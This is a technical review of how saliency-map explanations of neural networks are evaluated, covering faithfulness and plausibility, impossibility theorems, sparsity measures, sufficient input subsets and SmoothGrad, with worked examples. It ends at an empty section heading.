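Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They describe each measure by the comparisons it makes, the response it treats as favourable, and how it combines the results. They argue that "faithful" is a single requirement that leaves those choices open, and that the setting has to justify them. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and find that the purpose of the notice supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved.

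*DeepFaith* (2025), by contrast, argues that one map can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including infidelity and six that use only the order of the features. For those six, the proof assumes that the effect of preserving features is negatively correlated with the effect of removing them. This assumption fails for the single variables in 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃, where removing x₂ lowers the output more than removing x₁ does, and keeping only x₂ also lowers it more than keeping only x₁. The theorem may hold where features contribute more or less independently, but there is little reason to expect that in photographs.

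Measures of feature order also differ in how much of the ranking they test. The faithfulness score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* is the share of test inputs on which perturbing the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. A map can score perfectly even if it ranks all the features in between incorrectly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the whole ranking, adding or deleting features in order, and repeats its evaluation with a second kind of perturbation because the choice of perturbation can affect such scores.

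*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Two equally good models can rely on correlated features in opposite orders, so one fixed ranking cannot be right about both. This limits how stable a ranking can be across training runs, but it doesn't prevent a ranking from correctly describing a single trained network.

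### Plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. A map that outlines the gazelle in a photograph is a plausible explanation of the label "gazelle". But if the network recognises gazelles by the grass behind them, a faithful map would highlight the grass, even though people would find that implausible.

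Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject comparisons with human labels of the important features, since those labels reflect what the model ought to use. They use an invented system to show that improved user performance is weak evidence of faithfulness too. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the correct predictions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

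By this standard, some of Yeh and colleagues' evidence concerns plausibility. They report that their maps look cleaner and highlight the object, and that only one of the methods they compared picked out a whole bannister. Their bird and frog study is stronger evidence because each network's training and its performance on one half of the input alone determined the correct answer, and people only had to read the map.

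Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a judge relies on an explanation to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

Their definition is hard to test because nobody has an independent record of a network's reasoning process to check a map against. They found that existing tests rely on assumptions instead. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation that differs between two such inputs is unfaithful. In the running example, the raw gradient would count as unfaithful because it reverses its score for x₂ between the origin and (0, π/20), two points with the same output, even though the reversal is correct. The assumption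 makes map stability part of faithfulness, and it fails whenever the slope actually changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg collected these assumptions without endorsing them. They expect every method to fail on some counterexample, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information, and they ask for graded measures of when a method is faithful enough for a purpose. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach through different proxies.

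### The impossibility theorem

Another way to justify a saliency map without inspecting it is to show that its method satisfies certain axioms. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that a method satisfying two popular axioms, completeness and linearity, can still leave the user no better off than guessing. Their result covers completeness with either a single baseline or an average over many. Linearity means that the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps.

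The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a slight increase in a feature raises the output. It assumes that the class of models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its output farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The theorem also assumes that some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

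Two functions of one variable show the mechanism. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise with slope 3 from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then fall with slope −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. A rule that uses only the score must make the same prediction for both functions. If it predicts that the output rises with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, the same as a weighted coin. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because the score of a feature whose effect simply adds to the rest can be computed separately.

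The theorem covers integrated gradients and the common version of SHAP that fills in missing features from baseline data. It doesn't cover the raw gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete. In the example, the raw gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which is enough to answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that the raw gradient can succeed on local questions where integrated gradients and SHAP can fail. But methods outside the theorem can still fail, as the raw gradient's errors on larger steps show.

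This worst-case result shows that a rich class contains models for which the scores are useless for answering the question, but not how often training produces such a model. It also doesn't show that the axioms conflict. Integrated gradients satisfies both, which is why the theorem applies to it. The theorem therefore doesn't support Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata.

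Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model directly. For example, to find out whether raising a feature x from 1 to 1.2 raises the output, someone can run the model at several values in between. They argue that such repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. This works well for a precise question about a few features, but it is less useful to someone who has a photograph with thousands of pixels and doesn't yet know what to ask.

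Other methods that keep the usual axioms are unlikely to avoid the same problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness, linearity and the rule that unused features get a score of zero tend to force methods towards similar attributions.

### What a gradient tells someone who cannot query the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a negative result that does include the raw gradient. They consider a person who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction at one point. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions matching both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set matching the prediction alone. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a set of functions can fit random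 labels.

The raw gradient is not informative if all we know about the model is that it is differentiable. The gradient rules out some functions, but a differentiable function can have any slope at one point and do almost anything a short distance away, so the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well as the full class. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood.

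Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer vouches for one or the other. That seems right for a loan applicant who receives only the explanation, but it is too strong for an engineer who has the network and can test how far from the input the gradient still approximates the network's behavior.

In the running example, the second derivative with respect to x₂ never exceeds 40 in size, so the raw gradient's prediction for a step of length t is off by at most 20t². For a step of 0.01, the predicted change is 0.02, with an error of at most 0.002. For a step of 0.1, the predicted change is 0.2, but the error could also be as large as 0.2, so the gradient and the curvature bound are not enough to rule out that the step has no effect.

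## Minimality and its conflict with input sensitivity

A saliency map can describe a model correctly and still be too crowded to read. The raw gradient for a photograph gives some weight to thousands of pixels, and a person who wants to know why the network chose "gazelle" has to pick the reason out of them. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) call a map more minimal when fewer unnecessary features receive a significant value. They also warn that minimality may be in tension with input sensitivity. Whether the two conflict depends mostly on what "unnecessary" means, which the definition leaves open.

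### Minimality, sparsity and smoothness

A map is sparse if its total weight is concentrated on few features, and smooth if its values don't change abruptly between neighbouring pixels. Anyone can check both by looking at the map, but minimality also depends on the model, because the map alone isn't enough to tell which features were unnecessary.

Suppose an image is a row of ten pixels and the model adds up the first two, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. A map with all its weight on the seventh pixel is as sparse as possible, but that pixel has no effect on the output. A map with equal weight on all ten pixels is perfectly smooth, but it is neither sparse nor minimal. If the model instead added up all ten pixels, all ten would affect the output, and a map sparser than the uniform one would omit some of them.

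A blank saliency map is trivially minimal because it gives no weight to unnecessary features. Minimality is therefore useful only if the map also highlights enough of the features the prediction depends on.

### Measures of concentration

Most measures used for minimality actually measure sparsity. The simplest is the ratio of a map's largest score to its mean score, which Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) call Sparsity in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They proposed it because popular tests that remove or reveal parts of an image in order of score use only the ranking, so two maps that look very different can get the same result. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, uses the same ratio.

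Scores from different methods have different ranges, so Gomez and colleagues first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1:

S′ᵢ = (Sᵢ − S_min) / (S_max − S_min).

The largest score is then 1, and the ratio becomes 1 divided by the mean of S′. This rescaling makes the ratio unstable when the scores are nearly equal. If all ten scores in a map are the same, the formula divides zero by zero. Nine scores of 1 and one of 1.01 become nine 0s and a single 1, which gives a ratio of 10, the highest possible for ten features. Nine scores of 1 and one of 0.99 give 1.11, the lowest possible, even though the two original maps would look alike to a viewer.

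The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, avoids this problem. For d features it is

G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ aⱼ) · (d − k + 0.5) / d,

where a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest score. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the index to absolute values. *Smaller is Better* (2025) prints the formula without that step, and with signed scores the result can leave the intended range of 0 to 1. The map (−1, 1), for example, gets 1.5. If m of the d features share all the weight equally, G is 1 − m/d. A map with all its weight on one feature therefore gets 1 − 1/d, slightly less than the 1 that *Smaller is Better* gives for this case, though the gap is negligible for a photograph.

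Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy, which they call complexity. Each feature's share of the total weight is pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|, and the complexity of the map is

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A low complexity value means a simple map. One proposal is that explanations should have low complexity, high faithfulness and "low sensitivity", meaning map stability. The table compares the three measures on maps of ten features, using the ratio without rescaling.

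| Map | Maximum ÷ mean | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all ten features | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Equal weight on seven features | 1.43 | 0.3 | 1.95 |
| All weight on one feature | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |

None of these measures uses the model or the positions of the features, so randomly shuffling a map's scores among the pixels would leave all three values unchanged. *LaFAM* (2024) describes a Gini-based score as assessing whether the highlighted features are predictive and free of excess noise, but the index cannot detect this. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio does not take the model's output into account and recommend using it alongside other tests. In their comparison of six methods on one network that classifies bird species, Ablation-CAM produced the sparsest maps, with a ratio of 8.54, but Grad-CAM++, at 6.73, did best on the test that removes the highest-scoring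 areas first.

Averaging can also make maps less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an entropy of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. SmoothGrad also averages maps, but Boggust and colleagues say it can increase minimality by reducing noise.

The case for sparse maps assumes that sparser attributions are more informative because they reduce people's cognitive load, a premise stated in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024). This is plausible, but Gomez and colleagues say that user experiments are still needed to establish how much sparsity helps.

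### Sufficient input subsets

To find out which features a decision needs, someone has to run the model without some of them. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, do this by searching for sufficient input subsets, small sets of features whose values alone lead the model to the same decision. They treat a decision as an output f(x) at or above a threshold τ. To mask a feature, they replace its value with the feature's average in the data. Writing x_S for the input with only the features in S left unmasked, they look for separate subsets S₁, …, S_K that meet three criteria:

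- Each subset is enough by itself, so f(x_S) ≥ τ for every S in the collection.
- No smaller part of a subset is enough.
- With all the subsets masked, the remaining features are not enough.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the algorithm works greedily:

1. Starting from the full input, try masking each remaining feature in turn, and mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
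2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Keep that subset masked and repeat both steps on the remaining features, for as long as they can reach τ without it.

The first step continues even after the output falls below τ, because masking a further feature can sometimes raise it again.

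The function f = 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃ outputs 5 at (1, 1, 1). Suppose the masked value is 0 and the threshold is 2. Masking x₁ leaves 3, while masking x₂ or x₃ leaves 2, so x₁ is masked first. Masking either of the others then leaves 0. In the second step, restoring only one of those two keeps the output at 0, but restoring both raises it to 3, so the first subset is {x₂, x₃}. x₁ alone gives an output of 2, which meets the threshold, so it forms the second subset.

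So the first subset has two features when one would have been enough. Carter and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that masking any single feature in a subset brings the output below τ, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one the search passes through. Boggust and colleagues include a related check among their tests of minimality, which a map fails if removing a highlighted feature leaves the model's confidence at or above the threshold.

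Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews, with a threshold of 0.85. When they chose the same number of words by integrated gradients or LIME scores instead, the output often fell well short of the threshold. Adding words until the output reached it made the selections much longer. The comparison is biased towards their method, which searches directly for small sets of words that reach the threshold. Still, it shows that the highest-scoring words in an ordinary saliency map need not form a small sufficient set.

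The search is also slow. Finding the first subset among p features takes about p²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 1.26 billion for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Boggust and colleagues call the original algorithm prohibitively slow at this size. A faster variant that uses gradients took them on the order of ten seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second for the raw gradient.

### The argument for a conflict

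The tension that Boggust and colleagues mention can be set out as an argument:

1. An input-sensitive map gives weight to every feature whose change moves the output.
2. A minimal map leaves out features that the decision does not need.
3. When an input contains redundant evidence, some features move the output although the decision does not need them.

It follows that no map of such an input can be both input-sensitive and minimal.

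A simple model with ten equal features shows the conflict. Let f(x) = 0.1 · (x₁ + … + x₁₀), with a decision threshold of 0.7. Every feature equals 1, so the output is 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0. The raw gradient is 0.1 for every feature, so the map is uniform and has a Gini index of 0.

Ten features are tied at every step, so the subset algorithm masks them in an arbitrary order. It then restores seven, which brings the output to 0.7. The other three together reach only 0.3, so the search ends with a single subset. A map with 1 for the seven features and 0 for the rest has a Gini index of 0.3. This map is sparser than the gradient, and all seven features are needed to reach the decision. But the three omitted features affect the output exactly as much as the seven shown, so a reader who took the map as a list of what matters would wrongly dismiss them.

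The model does not determine which three features are left out, because all 120 ways to choose seven features out of ten are equally good. Averaging the 120 maps gives every feature a score of 0.7, which is the uniform map again. If three of the features contributed 0.099 instead of 0.1, the algorithm would always drop those three, although they are only 1% weaker.

The number of missing features also depends on the threshold:

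- At 0.95 the decision needs all ten, and the conflict disappears.
- At 0.6 the subset has six features and leaves out four.
- At 0.5 the algorithm finds two subsets of five, which between them cover every feature. Each is minimal by itself, but a map that combines them is uniform.

The model is the same in all three cases. Carter and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, and used 0.7 in their own experiments on handwritten digits.

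Even at a fixed threshold, the size of the smallest feature set depends on whether the set must preserve the decision or reverse it. Preserving the decision takes seven features, but masking any four reverses it, because the output falls to 0.6. Some of the methods that Carter and colleagues compare with theirs search for the smallest set whose removal changes the decision, so here they would highlight four features instead of seven.

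### Testing the premises

The first premise doesn't say how much weight a feature must get, so a map could satisfy it by giving seven of the ten features a score of 1 and the other three 0.001. The three small scores are arguably not significant, so the map is minimal too. But this works only for a requirement as weak as the Sensitivity(a) axiom, which sets no minimum size for a score. The map fails the check that features with higher scores should have larger effects, since all ten have the same effect.

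Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of redundancy. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), a map built by lowering one variable at a time gives both variables zero, while the subset algorithm, with a threshold of 1, returns two subsets of one variable each. The minimal map therefore highlights a variable that the other map leaves out, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. The expected conflict returns if the test also lowers both variables together, because both should then get weight, although one is enough for the decision.

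The conflict can arise without redundancy. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ at (1, 1), with a masked value of 0 and a threshold of 0.7. The output is 0.8, and x₂ lowers it, so an input-sensitive map gives x₂ some weight. The sufficient subset is {x₁}, because x₂ counts against the decision. Carter and colleagues note that their subsets never include such features when the model is linear, though a reader would need them to judge how close the decision was.

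Most of the dispute is about the second premise, because a feature can be "unnecessary" in two senses. If an unnecessary feature is one that can change without affecting the output, minimality is already half of input sensitivity, which requires a map to give such features no weight, so the two do not conflict. In the ten-feature example, the uniform gradient is fully minimal in this sense, although it has the worst possible Gini index. Dropping three features makes the map less input-sensitive but no more minimal.

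If "unnecessary" means that the decision does not need the feature, the conflict is real, but whether a feature is unnecessary depends on which others are kept. No single feature in the example is necessary, because any nine give an output of 0.9. Once three are masked, though, each of the remaining seven becomes necessary.

Boggust and colleagues seem to have the second sense in mind, since they say a less minimal map can reveal every amino acid that influences a prediction. But they also give the raw gradient's noise as an example of poor minimality, which sounds more like an objection to highlighting features with no effect. The raw gradient doesn't highlight features that have no effect under very small changes, because it gives a feature weight only if changing it slightly changes the score.

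Some apparent conflicts between minimality and input sensitivity come from judging them over different ranges of change. In f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), for example, someone might call x₂ unnecessary because it hardly affects the output over large steps, although the raw gradient at the origin correctly ranks it first for small ones. Over steps of about 1, a map with nearly all its weight on x₁ is both input-sensitive and minimal in the first sense. Once both properties are judged over the same range, the remaining choice is whether to identify the features that affect the output or those that are enough for the decision.

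### What users want from a map

The right choice depends on who will use the explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false positives, because acting on anything in it should change the outcome. The scientist can use domain knowledge to rule out false positives and would rather read a long list than miss something.

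Boggust and colleagues looked for such differences systematically. From 25 papers that introduce saliency methods and 33 evaluations, they derived ten attributes for documenting a method on a standard summary sheet, the saliency card:

- Five describe how the method works: whether it gives the same map every time, how much depends on settings the user must choose, whether it needs access to the inside of the model, how long it takes, and how easily a non-specialist can understand what the scores mean.
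- Three concern sensitivity to the input, to the target label and to the model itself.
- Two concern perception: minimality, and whether what a viewer sees in the map reflects the features' importance without misleading artefacts.

Boggust and colleagues leave faithfulness off their list of attributes because they consider it too broad. Methods often pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others, and a user may not care about a failure that doesn't affect the task. One developer they interviewed initially expected every method to be faithful. After going through the attributes, the developer asked for sensitivity to the label and the model, but did not care about input sensitivity. Someone who read only that the developer's method was "faithful" could have assumed that it was also input-sensitive.

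Splitting faithfulness into separate categories makes such misunderstandings less likely, but the new categories are still broad. Input sensitivity, for example, includes both infidelity, which compares the map with changes in the output, and max-sensitivity, on which a constant map gets a perfect score. A method could do well on one and badly on the other, so readers of the card still have to look at the individual tests.

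The interviews with nine people lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Eight participants had used saliency methods before, and the ninth was a radiologist who had not. They rated the attributes as follows.

| Participant | Minimality | Input sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computational biologist | Essential | Nice to have |
| Developer of methods for images and audio | Essential | Unimportant |
| Developer of general-purpose methods | Unimportant | Essential |
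| Developer who evaluates methods | Nice to have | Unimportant |
| Two machine learning researchers | Unimportant | Essential |
| Fairness researcher | Nice to have | Essential |
| Consultant | Nice to have | Essential |
| Radiologist | Unimportant | Not discussed |

The computational biologist trains models on long amino acid sequences, and biochemists then check whether the highlighted features make biological sense. If the saliency map is not minimal, the biochemists might have to work through interactions among hundreds of amino acids. The developer of general-purpose methods examines a few inputs by hand and wants to see every relevant feature, because a minimal map might hide a spurious correlation the model has learned. In the ten-feature example, the developer would need the uniform map, while the biologist might be content with seven features.

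Participants also disagreed about the importance of input sensitivity. One of the machine learning researchers regularly alters image backgrounds to test models, and needs maps that give no weight to changes the model ignores. The developer of methods for images and audio works only with data similar to the training data, and was not worried about perturbations. Boggust told MIT News, in *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, that no two participants had the same priorities, even when they had the same role.

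None of the nine participants rated both minimality and input sensitivity essential, so the conflict would seldom have forced a hard choice for them. The sample is too small to show how common either preference is, and four of the nine came from the research team's professional network. The others answered an open call within the team's organisations and on Twitter. The ratings also reflect what participants said they wanted, which may differ from what would help them most.

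Boggust and colleagues report, for example, that the radiologist did not expect a minimal map, being used to noise in medical images as a way to allow for measurement uncertainty. But the specks in a gradient map reflect how the network responds to individual pixels and do not come from a scanner. Someone who has never worked with saliency maps could easily mistake them for the noise in medical images.

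## How averaging over noisy copies of the input works

SmoothGrad reduces the specks in a raw gradient map by adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient, and averaging over many repetitions. The noise is needed because the gradient computation has no random step, so repeating it on the same image puts the same specks in the same places. Hospital scans can be averaged without adding noise because their random noise already changes from one scan to the next.

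### The algorithm

The method of Smilkov and colleagues has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of copies n. For an image x and a fixed class, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each colour value of each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at this noisy copy. The class stays the same even if the network would classify the copy differently.
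3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradients, and average them pixel by pixel.

If g is the raw gradient and εₖ is the noise in copy k, the map is

M(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ g(x + εₖ).

Smilkov and colleagues found that, for ImageNet photographs, maps drawn from the absolute values of the derivatives were clearer than maps drawn from the signed values. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few very large derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

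They recommend a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, although the best level varied between images, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Others have mostly used similar settings. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses 50 copies and 15% noise. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 50 copies and 10% noise for a different kind of map, which shows the parts of a training image that influenced a prediction on a test image.

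On the usual scale of 0 to 255, noise of 10% to 20% has a standard deviation of about 25 to 51 levels, which is easy to see. The evidence that derivatives fluctuate came from a line between an image and a copy with noise of only 0.01. If pixel values span a range of at least 1, the recommended noise is at least ten times larger. So even if the fluctuations on that short line are meaningless, SmoothGrad also averages over much larger changes, which this evidence doesn't cover.

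### The original evidence

Smilkov and colleagues had no record of which pixels mattered, so they judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found that SmoothGrad consistently gave more visually coherent maps than the raw gradient or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

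They also compared maps for two classes in the same image. If an image contains a monkey and a spoon, for example, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey. They scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the result. In the examples they show, SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods.

Smilkov and colleagues reported no scores or independent raters for either comparison, and they also chose the noise level by looking at maps. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the comparisons are evidence of plausibility and not of faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited and that the sharpening might have a different cause from the one they proposed, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

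### The gradient of a blurred model

As the number of copies grows, the average settles on the expected gradient E[g(x + ε)]. This has an exact interpretation. Define a blurred score as the average of the original score over all possible noisy copies:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, explains that averaging a function over random noise is the same as convolving it with the noise's probability density. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that SmoothGrad equals the gradient of this convolved function:

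∇f_σ(x) = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[g(x + ε)].

The middle step moves the derivative inside the average. This works because a derivative is a limit of differences, and the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect the result, because a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one. But the identity would fail if the score had a jump. For example, a step function has a gradient of 0 at every copy, so its average gradient is 0, whereas the blurred step has a slope.

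SmoothGrad therefore reports the true gradient of a surrogate, f_σ, instead of the original model's gradient. The surrogate blurs the model's score as a function of the image, not the photograph or the saliency map. SmoothGrad never averages a pixel's saliency value with its neighbours', so any smoothness in the map comes from how the surrogate responds to neighbouring pixels.

How much the blur removes depends on how quickly the score fluctuates. For a wave of frequency ω in one input,

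E[sin(ω(x + ε))] = sin(ωx) · E[cos(ωε)] + cos(ωx) · E[sin(ωε)] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx).

The term with E[sin(ωε)] vanishes because positive and negative noise are equally likely, and E[cos(ωε)] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) is a standard property of the normal distribution. Averaging therefore reduces the wave's height without changing its frequency or position. The wave keeps 88% of its height at σω = 0.5, 61% at σω = 1, 14% at σω = 2, and almost none at σω = 4. Averaging leaves a straight line unchanged because the noise averages to 0.

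In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), the frequency is 20, so

f_σ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 · exp(−200σ²) · sin(20x₂),

and the map at the origin is (1, 2 · exp(−200σ²)). The table gives the map at several noise levels, the larger score's share of the total weight, and the max-sensitivity for radius 0.1.

| σ | Map at the origin | Larger score's share | Largest change within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
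| 0 (raw gradient) | (1, 2) | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| 0.05 | (1, 1.21) | 0.55 | 1.72 |
| 0.059 | (1, 1.00) | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.27) | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.0007) | 1.00 | 0.001 |

At σ = 0.1 the ranking has flipped, and SmoothGrad gives x₁ almost four times the weight of x₂. The map is also much more stable, because smoothing multiplies the sine wave by 0.135 and so shrinks every change in its slope by the same proportion. However, the map now differs more from the raw gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove an upper bound on this difference that is proportional to σ.

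These weights are the same as those of the map with the least infidelity under Gaussian perturbations. The link is Stein's lemma, which gives the blurred gradient from the model's outputs alone:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ².

Someone who can run a model but cannot see its gradients can therefore still estimate a SmoothGrad map.

Averaging can also make the map more stable for functions other than sine waves. Wang and colleagues prove that if the output always stays between −F and F, the smoothed map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance. The raw gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit because it jumps. The bound can be loose. For the sine term, F is 0.1, so at σ = 0.1 the bound is 20, while the true maximum is 5.4.

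### A dispute about smoothing

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the gradient at the noisy copies as a Taylor series and averaged the terms. The odd terms cancel, and for one variable the result is

g(x) + (σ²/2) · g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) · g⁗(x) + …

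They found that the average expands into the raw gradient followed by higher derivatives, with no term that represents smoothing. They suggested that the higher derivatives might themselves help explain a model.

The series is correct for sufficiently smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the smoothing comes from the sum of the terms, not from any single term. For x₂ in the running example with σ = 0.1, the series is 2 − 4 + 4 − 2.67 + 1.33 − 0.53 + …, which adds up to 0.27, the slope of the blurred model. The first two terms alone add up to −2.

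The expansion also describes ReLU networks poorly. Away from the kinks, the logit is exactly linear, so all higher derivatives are zero and the series gives the raw gradient at any noise level. The real average differs because some copies land beyond a kink, where the slope is different. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and defend the expansion by citing proofs that a network can approximate any smooth function. Those proofs do not give a ReLU network the higher derivatives that the series needs, whereas the blurred-model identity works without them.

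### Cost and sampling error

Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation as the raw gradient. The copies don't depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once. The computation multiplies when SmoothGrad averages a method that already needs many gradients. For example, integrated gradients with 50 points on each path and 50 noisy copies takes 2,500 gradients.

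Sampling is still far cheaper than computing the average exactly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a grid with only two noise settings for each would have 2 to the power of 150,528 points. The error of a random average doesn't depend on the number of pixels. For each pixel its standard deviation is

s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of that pixel's derivative across the noisy copies. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

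For x₂ in the running example, with σ = 0.1, the derivative has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 1.39. Averaging over 50 copies therefore estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.20, and using 200 copies reduces the error to 0.10. Fifty copies are enough to rank x₁ above x₂ almost every time, but they give only a rough estimate of the score for x₂.

A map can therefore still contain sampling error after it stops changing visibly. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) show a map of one dog photograph that settled at around 50 to 70 copies but still had visible noise at 100. They take the remaining noise to be a defect of the method. But some of the remaining specks could be sampling error, which falls only from 14% of s at 50 copies to 10% at 100, a difference that may be hard to see. Others could be real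 detail in the blurred model.

### Why averaging can make a map more or less sparse

Noisy maps look crowded, and SmoothGrad can make them sparser. In the running example, the larger score's share of the weight is 0.79 at σ = 0.1, up from 0.67. As σ increases, the share first falls to 0.50, where the map is uniform, because x₂ starts with the larger score and smoothing has to lower it to x₁'s level before x₁ can stand out.

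Averaging can also give weight to features that had none. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9). The raw gradient is (1, 0), because x₁ is larger and small changes to x₂ have no effect. With σ = 0.1, the noise makes x₂ the larger variable in 24% of copies, where the gradient is (0, 1). The average is (0.76, 0.24), so the larger score's share falls from 1 to 0.76. The added weight on x₂ reflects a real effect, since raising x₂ by more than 0.1 raises the output.

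In the same photograph, the blur can shrink the scores of pixels whose derivatives keep changing sign and spread weight to pixels that affect the output only at nearby inputs. Sampling error also makes the map less sparse, since a pixel whose true average is 0 gets a small random score from any finite number of copies.

Zhou and colleagues measured the net effect using ImageNet photographs and three networks. They scored sparseness with the Gini index, following *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after averaging, and a higher score means a sparser map.

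| Method averaged | VGG16 | Inception V3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.542 → 0.533 | 0.555 → 0.542 | 0.563 → 0.554 |
| Gradient times input | 0.620 → 0.607 | 0.615 → 0.599 | 0.630 → 0.618 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.639 → 0.637 | 0.635 → 0.639 | 0.629 → 0.625 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0.628 → 0.623 | 0.708 → 0.756 | 0.618 → 0.617 |

Averaging lowered sparseness in ten of these twelve cases, including all three for the raw gradient. Most of the differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues give no error ranges, so the results are weak evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps less sparse, but better evidence against assuming that it makes them sparser. The maps that Smilkov and colleagues preferred may look cleaner because their highlights are grouped on the object, and the Gini index does not measure grouping.

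### Absolute values, squares and variance

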